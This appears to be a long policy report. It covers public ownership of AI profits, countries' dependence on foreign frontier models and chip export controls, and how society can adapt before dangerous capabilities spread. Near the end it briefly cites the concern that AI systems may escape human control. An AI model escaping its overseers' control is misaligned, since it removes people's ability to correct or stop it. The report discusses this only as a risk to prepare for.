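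The effect is large for such a small sum. Jha and Shayo found that people who received assets had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions. The recipients were not simply voting for their own profit, since one vote could not noticeably raise the value of their assets.

In a similar experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people money to invest over six weeks (*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, 2021). Those who invested in shares moved to the right on personal responsibility, equality and economic policy, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. People who owned AI shares might similarly become less willing to regulate AI companies. They might also become more eager to prevent a disaster that would ruin their investment, much as the Israeli participants took the risks of conflict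 more seriously.

Jha's landowners already sat in Parliament and the Israeli participants could already vote, so shares only changed how they used the political power they had. The participants in the experiments also managed their own assets and had reason to follow the news about them. People who receive a yearly payment from a national fund would probably learn less and change their views less.

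### From the windfall clause to a token tax

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed an early plan for sharing AI profits. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The company would give up little by promising this while such profits seem unlikely, and a contract would make the promise hard to break later.

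The clause's illustrative schedule works like income tax, but measures profits as a share of world output. A company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $100 billion in profits would owe nothing. One with $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or roughly $21 for each person on Earth. The clause would therefore raise money only after AI had transformed the world.

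Other plans would give the public shares in AI companies without waiting for profits. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay with their own equity. Suppose a company has 100 shares and issues another 100 to a public fund without charge. The fund then owns half the company. The company pays no cash, and the existing shareholders bear the cost because their stake is halved. To give the fund a 5% stake instead, the company would issue about five new shares.

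Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would tax large AI companies by transferring half of their shares to a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. He expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds that a company issuing more shares later, even to pay its staff, would have to give the fund half of them. Companies would also have to separate their AI business from the rest, which would be difficult for a company like Google that uses AI in most of its products.

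Sam Altman reportedly suggested a much smaller stake of 5%. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's share would be worth $42.6 billion and that other leading US developers would also give up 5%. This account comes from two unnamed people, and Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* reports that OpenAI declined to comment. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, the Treasury Secretary wanted to use the shares for children's investment accounts, while the Commerce Secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

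A token tax would instead collect money when customers use AI. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers commonly charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale, partly because governments would lose tax revenue if AI replaced workers. The hedge fund Bridgewater wants to use the money to buy shares in AI companies for citizens. It estimates that a 35% tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would spend the revenue on jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment.

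If companies passed on the whole tax, $100 worth of AI use would cost customers $135. That would make it harder for small firms to afford the best models, so the tax could widen the access gap even as it shared profits with the public. A tax at the point of sale would also miss models that a developer keeps for its own research and open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Critics doubt that the government could measure AI use well enough to tax it, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026).

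Anthropic announced a fund of its own in October. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund's possible uses include large donations to charities and payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's wording also doesn't specify whether each 50% rise is measured from the original baseline or from the previous step. If the company's value doubled from the baseline, the stake could reach 9% under the first reading but only 7% under the second.

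| Plan | What goes in | Who controls it | Who benefits | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A share of extraordinary profits | Whoever the contract names | People worldwide | Proposal from 2020 with no known signatory |
| Altman's stake | 5% of leading US developers | A US government vehicle | Americans | Early talks, reported in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | Seven commissioners | Americans | Introduced in June 2026, almost no chance of passing |
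| Jobs bill | A tax on tokens | Congress and federal agencies | Displaced workers and users of public services | Proposed by September 2026 |
| Bridgewater's plan | A 35% tax on AI use, spent on shares | Individual citizens | Americans | Informal talks with both parties, reported in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its own shares, perhaps more later | Anthropic | Charities or groups that Anthropic chooses | Announced in October 2026, subject to stockholder approval |

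### What each American would get

The payments would be small unless the public owned a very large part of the industry. The table below shows the payments if a fund paid out 4% of its value a year and divided the money equally among 340 million Americans.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $5 |
| Anthropic's fund, at the top of the range estimated before its listing | $100 billion | $12 |
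| A broad 5% fund, valued generously | $800 billion | $94 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $824 |

If a 50% stake in the companies in Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion, so even the $800 billion in the third row is optimistic. Sanders promises more than $1,000 a person because his fund would pay out 5% a year. A national fund would need about $37 trillion to match Alaska's fund per resident.

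It's also unclear where Sanders's fund would get the cash. Norway's fund receives dividends and interest from thousands of investments, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still losing money in June, according to TAG24. If the companies pay no dividends, the fund can pay the public only by selling shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake in the industry would shrink to about 30% in ten years. By the time AI had replaced many workers, the public might have a much smaller stake and much less income from it than the plan had promised.

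### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it makes a rule that lowers their price. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that it would also have reason never to let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want this protection, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The US government, for example, paid $8.9 billion for 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Artvoice puts the stake's later value at $67 billion. At that value, a rule that cut Intel's share price by a tenth would cost the government $6.7 billion on paper.

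The government already has an interest in the companies' profits, though, because it taxes them at 21%. A 5% stake would raise its share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60. If tax revenue has not stopped the government from regulating profitable industries, a 5% stake should not make it much less willing to regulate AI companies, but a 50% stake in every large one might.

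Some evidence suggests that regulators treat public owners more gently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. Governments ran these facilities themselves, so the result may not apply to a fund with a small stake in a private company, but it is a reason to worry about a large stake.

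According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026), Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent than the administration's deals with companies like Intel and would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules can stop officials from deciding cases that affect their own savings, but they do little when a whole government has come to rely on the revenue. Norway avoids most of this problem because its sovereign wealth fund owns no Norwegian companies, so regulating Norwegian business doesn't reduce the value of the fund's shares. The US government could do something similar by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a wide range of other investments.

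Public ownership can also concentrate power. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions "that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary that AP obtained. That would give seven political appointees a strong influence over every leading developer, and a president who chose loyal commissioners would gain much of that influence. Norway limits the danger by capping its holding in any one company at 10%, as critics of Sanders's plan have pointed out.

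Owning shares doesn't guarantee influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. The founders' special share carries a majority of those votes but no claim on profits. A public fund could therefore collect half of Anthropic's profits and still be unable to outvote the founders, unless the law changed the company's voting rules.

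A government could use this separation by holding non-voting shares for the income, which would keep the commissioners out of the companies' decisions, and setting rules for safety and access through ordinary legislation. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares without votes, but Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing from them and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A government that bought shares could likewise require, by contract, a published process for deciding who may use the most capable models.

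### When payments stop or shares fall

Walker's veto in Alaska shows that a government can cut a payment that voters have defended for decades. Anthropic's fund gives the public less protection than Alaska's. The company owns the fund outright, its board may decline to add shares, and none of the possible recipients has a right to any money. The fund may still do a lot of good, but it is closer to a corporate foundation than to a publicly owned fund.

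Bridgewater proposes giving the shares to individuals. Its chief investment officer, Greg Jensen, argues that politicians would then have less control over when and how much people are paid. This is probably right, since taking someone's property is harder than reducing next year's dividend. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or put them into funds that collapsed, and managers and wealthy investors gained control of much of the economy. A rule against selling for, say, ten years would slow this, but it would hurt people who needed the money sooner.

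Falling prices endanger any fund that holds mostly AI shares. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, a period in which its chief executive suddenly resigned. At the end of November, after the board had brought him back, the shares were still about 36% below their peak, according to UA.News' *Пенсионные фонды имеют до $706,6 млрд в акциях ИИ*, relaying a Fortune report. American state and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related shares at the end of June, so part of the public already bears this risk. If such losses last, governments may have to raise taxes or cut services to pay promised pensions.

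Sanders told AP that taxpayers would not lose money in a crash, since the fund would get its shares for nothing. But people who relied on the payments would lose income. If his $7 trillion fund fell by as much as Nvidia did, a 4% payment would drop from $824 to about $430. Alaska limits such swings by basing the amount it can withdraw on its own fund's average value over five years. With the same rule, the payment in the first year of the crash would be about $745, and it would fall further only if prices stayed low.

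One reason to hold AI shares despite this risk is that they may do well when workers do badly. If AI replaces many jobs and its owners keep the gains, the shares should rise when people need the income. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will fall, but more people will still have their wages. The shares would not offer this protection if AI replaced workers while competition among developers kept prices and profits low. Customers would then get most of the gains, and a fund that owned shares across the whole economy would protect people better than one that owned only AI companies.

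### People the money does not reach

The fund could make people better off without reducing the power of those who control access to AI. The $94 from an $800 billion fund would pay for less than five months of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. It wouldn't give anyone access to a restricted model, and no amount of money would have put a company on the list of customers approved for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who received the dividend would also have no new right to an explanation or an appeal if they were denied access.

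Most of these plans would give foreigners nothing. Sanders says AI's wealth should benefit humanity because humanity's knowledge made it possible, but his bill would pay only Americans. Dividing the same 4% payment among 8.2 billion people would give each about $34 a year. That would mean much more to a very poor household than $824 means to the average American, but American voters would probably not accept that trade. The windfall clause was meant to benefit people everywhere, and Anthropic's announcement does not limit its fund's payments to one country.

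Other governments can invest for their own citizens. Norway's fund already owns American technology shares, and Anthropic's stock market listing lets other funds buy its shares. Canada plans to start a fund with C$25 billion of government money and raise more by selling loss-protected notes to savers, according to Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026). The fund will invest only in Canadian companies. The government has separately agreed to put up to C$1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and describes this as the kind of investment the fund could make. Most poor countries have no AI developer of their own to invest in and no spare money to buy shares in foreign ones.

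## Countries that depend on another country's technology

A country without a frontier developer depends on foreign companies for the strongest models, and on the governments that regulate those companies. No foreign government had a say in the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models. Countries have previously depended on foreigners for machines, technical knowledge and nuclear fuel, and tried several ways to reduce that dependence.

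### How trade becomes leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how the Nazi government had used trade to gain power over smaller neighbours. He separated two effects of trade. The supply effect is the direct gain in strength from imports such as oil and metals. The influence effect comes from the partner's fear of losing the trade. Any trade that benefits a partner can give a government this influence, because the government can stop it.

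Bulgaria was his clearest case. In 1938 it bought 52% of its imports from Germany and sold 59% of its exports there, but this trade made up only about 1% of Germany's total. Ending it would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but hardly noticeable in Germany.

Hirschman's reasoning resembles Emerson's, but he paid more attention to time and domestic politics. A country that could eventually find other buyers may still give in because it cannot survive the months of adjustment. Bulgarian exporters who sold mainly to Germany had good reason to press their own government to stay on friendly terms with Berlin. Companies that resell American AI services or rent land to American data centres might lobby their governments in the same way.

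In later work, Hirschman thought he had made the weaker country's position look too hopeless. A small country thinks about its powerful partner constantly, while the partner has many other concerns. The small country may therefore work much harder to escape its dependence than the large one does to maintain it.

Hirschman mostly looked at pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, looks at networks. Farrell and Newman argue that finance and the internet run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. They call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

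The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, both to obtain payment records and to cut off another country's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, some of which were stored in an American data centre. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The United States needed European cooperation for this because SWIFT is Belgian. Iran's oil exports roughly halved that year, but a European oil embargo began at about the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the disconnection alone.

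A company that runs a frontier model is a hub of this kind. If a trade ministry uses an American model to draft its negotiating position, American officials can order the company that runs the model to hand over its records. The ministry might accept the risk of losing access but still object to being watched, and the two problems need different remedies. Adding a second foreign supplier protects the ministry against losing access, but it also gives another company the ministry's documents.

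### Mechanics who left Britain

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law. An Act of 1718 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and a worker abroad who ignored an official warning to return within six months could lose his property in Britain. From the 1770s Parliament banned the export of much textile machinery, along with tools and plans. It repealed the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824, began licensing some machinery exports in 1825, and ended the machinery ban in 1843.

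The knowledge spread anyway, mostly through people who took it abroad. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a mill with copied machines near Düsseldorf, at a place he named Cromford. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines that nobody could make work. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, emigrated in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. By the end of 1790 Slater had machines working in Brown's business. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family later sold them across Europe. By 1825, at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent.

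The first copies appeared in Germany about 13 years after Cromford and in the United States about 19 years after. The law may have caused only part of this delay. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the early machines were profitable in Britain because wages there were high, and that employers in countries with cheap labour had less reason to want them.

Brown's machines were useless without someone who could adjust and repair them, which is why a ban on exporting equipment can work for a time even when smuggling is easy. Slater brought that skill. AI researchers also carry unwritten knowledge when they change jobs, and a country can recruit them. But a mechanic like Slater could build a spinning frame from wood and iron, which Rhode Island had. A researcher cannot build a frontier model in a country without advanced chips, and very few companies can make them.

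### Japan pays for knowledge and writes it down

After 1868, Japan's new government hired foreign engineers, teachers and advisers for expertise the country lacked, employing about 500 of them at one time in the mid-1870s. They were expensive. The British director of the railways earned 2,000 yen a month, while Japan's chief minister earned 800. The government had them train their own replacements, at the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo and elsewhere, and let most contracts lapse once Japanese graduates could do the work.

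The government also paid for translation on a large scale. Translators first had to invent Japanese words for many technical terms and publish dictionaries of them. A private firm had little reason to pay for this work, since its competitors could use the same dictionaries.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein tested whether this effort helped industry. They used library catalogues to count technical books in different languages, and British patents to estimate how much each industry could gain from the new knowledge. Only countries whose people could read about the technology in their own language, or in a colonial ruler's, became relatively better at the industries with the most to gain. Japan started to follow this pattern only after the amount of technical writing in Japanese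 reached, in the 1880s, about the level that German had in 1870.

Comparing industries within Japan is more convincing than comparing Japan with China or Turkey, because a general improvement in government or banking should have helped all industries. The timing is weaker evidence, since Japan was also building railways, training engineers and selling state factories in those years. Some industries may have gained more from these changes than others.

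Translation costs much less now, partly because AI does it well. The greater obstacle for a country copying Japan today is that leading developers don't publish how they build their models. Japan could read British patents because inventors had to publish their inventions to get one. A country can still use open-weight models to train people, though developers usually don't release the training data and code. Those people could run a replacement if a foreign supplier left, just as Japanese graduates ran the railways.

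### Reactors in exchange for renouncing weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain about access to a dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear power and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The countries that had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

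Supplier countries provided a good deal of nuclear technology to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975, started its first American-built power reactor in 1978, and by 2009 had learned enough to win a contract for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But its agreements with the United States long kept it from enriching its own uranium, so it depended on other countries for fuel even while it sold reactors abroad.

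Most of the disputes have concerned enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel, because both can produce material for bombs. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of the most sensitive technology. Many members of the treaty objected that the exporters had changed the bargain without them. They objected again in 2008, when the group exempted India from its usual conditions, because India was still outside the treaty and would get much of what members had received in return for giving up weapons. Iran insists that the treaty entitles it to enrich uranium, and the United States disagrees.

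Iran's experience also shows that a country investing in foreign technology may recover its money without ever getting the product. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent France $1 billion and took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium there. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its order. It later asked for its share of the fuel, but France refused. Iran got its money back in a 1991 settlement but never received any enriched uranium.

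Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from this reserve if political events interrupt its normal supply. For AI, a neutral body could similarly hold a copy of an older frontier model and run it for countries that lose access. Developers would have more reason to worry about theft than uranium suppliers do, because a thief can copy a model any number of times. Inspectors would also find misuse harder to detect, because they can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but using a model to plan an attack leaves no missing material.

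### The American chip rule of November 2026

Current controls cover chips as well as models. In the early 2020s the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies then rented time on such chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 19 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to stop this.

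The first part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 of them. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several linked sites. It also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and operators that already served them have 90 days to get one.

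The second part requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, except in deals between preapproved companies. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This is the influence effect Hirschman described, since a government that depends on American customers for its other exports has to police its data centres for Washington.

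The exemption for American companies makes the rule's effects very uneven. According to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, operators with Chinese customers are affected most, followed by anyone who wants to own chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. A firm that rents from an American cloud company will be affected much less. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a "two-tier" market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

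Malaysia, which has said it will comply with US rules on AI chips, has the most to lose in the region. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of current construction would reduce growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is small for an economy growing at about 5% a year, but the estimate covers lost data-centre business and is little guide to what would happen if Malaysian hospitals, banks and ministries lost the AI they use.

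The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chips or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also asked Congress to extend its powers to such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had them. BIS now claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A court could take years to settle this, and lenders to an operator in Kuala Lumpur may not wait that long. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a late licence can reduce a project's income and the value of its collateral.

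### China's draft export catalogue

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 40 technologies to add to the country's catalogue of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of these technologies since the day it was announced. This gives Beijing a record of who is exporting what, and to whom, before it decides which exports to stop.

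Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes China's export bans and licence requirements for AI. The bans cover, for example, AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as core data. The most important licence requirement covers the weights, source code and design of large models. It applies to a model if training it took at least 10^26 calculations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

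No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to an analysis by ChinaTalk (2026), and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Only four had passed the second, though other developers may soon. The third could cover many more, because companies rank models in dozens of ways and the draft does not specify which ranking applies.

How a foreign customer gets a restricted model matters as much as which model it is.

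| How a customer abroad gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Uses the model over the internet or in an app | No control |
| Waits for a developer to publish new weights | Licence, which the ministry says will be automatic |
| Uses a copy in the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Has a copy installed on its own servers | Licence |

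The draft has not yet stopped Chinese developers from publishing. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then released models, according to a state-media account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续*. Officials grant this licence automatically, but they could start to refuse it. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That would give governments that want Chinese models on their own servers a reason to join.

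The American rule and the Chinese draft have different stated aims, but both push a third country toward services that a foreign supplier can end in a day. The country can easily rent chips from an American cloud company or use a Chinese model over the internet, but it needs a foreign official's permission to own the chips or to have a Chinese developer install its best model inside the country.

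### What a middle-sized country can do

Leicht's proposal relies on electricity and land, which many countries have and American companies need. A government would offer cheap power to American data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. If a company broke that guarantee, the government could cut the power and leave the company's expensive chips idle. If Washington ordered the company to cut off access, it would face complaints from American companies.

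A data centre that draws 500 megawatts all year uses about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, so a subsidy of two cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $88 million a year. Leicht accepts that investors would want generous terms for taking the risk. The November rule makes his deal easier in some ways, because American companies can bring chips into the five listed countries without a licence.

This arrangement is weak because the company cannot make promises on behalf of its government. Commercial contracts usually excuse a party from doing what the law forbids, so a company that obeyed an American order might not be in breach. The contract would have to let the host country cut the power even without a breach, which investors would resist. Anthropic complied immediately in June, and nobody knows whether a few foreign data centres would have changed the US government's decision.

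Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against losing access, since nobody can take back a copy that a government has downloaded. The government still has to pay for chips and for people to run the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 25 chips, and a national service needs many copies. The downloaded model is also already behind the most advanced models, and it will fall further behind if developers stop publishing new ones.

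Several countries have paid for their own models. Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025, trained on a public supercomputer and published with its data and methods. It has 70 billion parameters and was well behind the frontier at release. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete for state-supplied computing, with regular rounds of elimination. The European Union announced a plan that year to raise €20 billion for four or five very large computing centres, which suggests how much even the equipment costs. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier systems today, but he thinks they should keep some ability to build in case everything else fails. A group of countries could afford a better model by sharing the cost, but they would have to agree on where to put it and who gets access in an emergency. Location matters because the host country could cut off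 the other owners. Iran, for example, owned part of Eurodif, whose uranium enrichment plant was in France.

A country can also buy from several suppliers. This requires little beyond extra contracts and the work of keeping systems compatible, but it offers little protection when one government controls access to all of them, as with OpenAI and Anthropic in June. Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and Chinese developers fall under other governments, but their models may be weaker, and a Chinese supplier brings its own risk of surveillance.

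| Option | Main cost | Time before it helps | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for guaranteed access | Cheap power, perhaps $90 million a year | Two years or more to build | The company's promise and Washington's consent |
| Open-weight models | Chips and trained staff | Months, if it has the chips | New releases, and foreign chips |
| National or joint model | Billions, repeated for each generation | Several years | Foreign chips, and partners if it is joint |
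| Several suppliers | Extra contracts and testing | Weeks to months | The governments that control the suppliers |

### Six months without access

Suppose a country's firms and public services gain $100 million a month from American frontier models, and Washington then cuts them off for six months. What they lose depends on how long they take to switch and how good the replacement is:

loss = months to switch × 100 + remaining months × (100 − monthly value of the replacement).

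A country with no preparation needs four months to find chips, install an open-weight model and rebuild its software around that model. If the open-weight model is worth $60 million a month, the country loses $100 million a month for four months and $40 million a month for the next two, or $480 million in total. The table uses invented figures for the other cases.

| Preparation | Months to switch | Monthly value of replacement | Loss ($ million) |
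|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 60 | 480 |
| Open-weight model already running | 0.5 | 60 | 270 |
| National model already running | 0.5 | 50 | 325 |
| Second supplier, also American | 4 | 60 | 480 |
| Second supplier under another government | 0.5 | 70 | 215 |
| Access guarantee that holds | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Access guarantee that fails | 4 | 60 | 480 |

The second American supplier does not help here because the US government has cut off both. If only one company had chosen to withdraw, and its rival's model were worth $90 million a month, the same arrangement would have reduced the loss to $105 million.

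Switching quickly matters more than the quality of the replacement. The prepared country with an open-weight model uses the same replacement as the unprepared one, but saves $210 million by switching three and a half months sooner. A better replacement worth $80 million would save the unprepared country only $40 million. This is Hirschman's point about the time of adjustment, and it is a reason to run a modest replacement every day rather than plan to install an excellent one after a cut-off.

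The national model does slightly worse than the open-weight one and costs far more. Its advantage would appear only over several years, if China and other countries stopped allowing new open-weight releases. The country would then have people who could keep improving a model, while its neighbours ran old copies.

The guarantee protects the host country completely or not at all. If the data centre cost $20 billion and its equipment lasts five years, six months without power would cost the company about $2 billion. That is four times what the host would lose, so the company has a strong reason to keep its promise. But the official who orders the cut-off bears none of that cost. The host could try to run an open-weight model on the idle chips, but in the five listed countries it would need a licence to take them over from the government that had just cut it off. A host that already had a model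 running on other chips would lose $270 million instead of $480 million, so the guarantee is much safer with a replacement than alone.

The result is different for a short cut-off like the June controls, which lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. In that time, the unprepared country would lose $60 million, and the country with an open-weight model would still lose $54 million because it would spend most of the period switching. Only services that can change models within hours gain much from preparing for such a short cut-off.

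All of these figures are average losses, and some users would suffer far more than others. A law firm can work more slowly for six months, but a team defending a power grid against attackers who still have the best model may have no adequate replacement. A country with limited chips should therefore decide in advance to give them to such teams first.

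## Using the months before a capability becomes widely available

Restricting access to a dangerous AI capability stops working once someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time before this happens an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, so they can prepare.

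Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the moving frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The best model costs more to train each year, so a government can track the few companies that can afford it. But once one company has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She therefore thinks that trying to withhold such abilities permanently would fail and threaten people's freedom.

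Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner, since preparation can start as soon as a forecast is clear. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because companies' own tests showed their models were close to giving that help.

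She doesn't promise this will be enough. Several dangers might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have far more experience with misused technology than with systems like these.

### Avoid, defend and repair

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what people could do in the months before a capability becomes widely available. It describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and this leads to wider damage. Restricting access interferes with the spread, while adaptation works on the three steps that follow.

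| Measure | What it achieves | Against AI-written emails that trick staff into giving access | Against attacks on power or water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer attempts | Keep staff contact details private | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defend | Fewer successes | Train staff, and let few of them open sensitive files | Find and fix software flaws |
| Repair | Less damage from each success | Put false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power |

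Even the repair measures must be prepared in advance. A hospital needs to install its generator before a blackout, and false documents can only mislead a thief if they are on the server before the theft.

Bernardi and colleagues expect powerful models to become harder to restrict as more developers can afford to build them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. They recommend releasing strong models in stages, which gives people time to assess the danger, choose a response and check that it works. The delays measured so far before a capability becomes widely available last months, but Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

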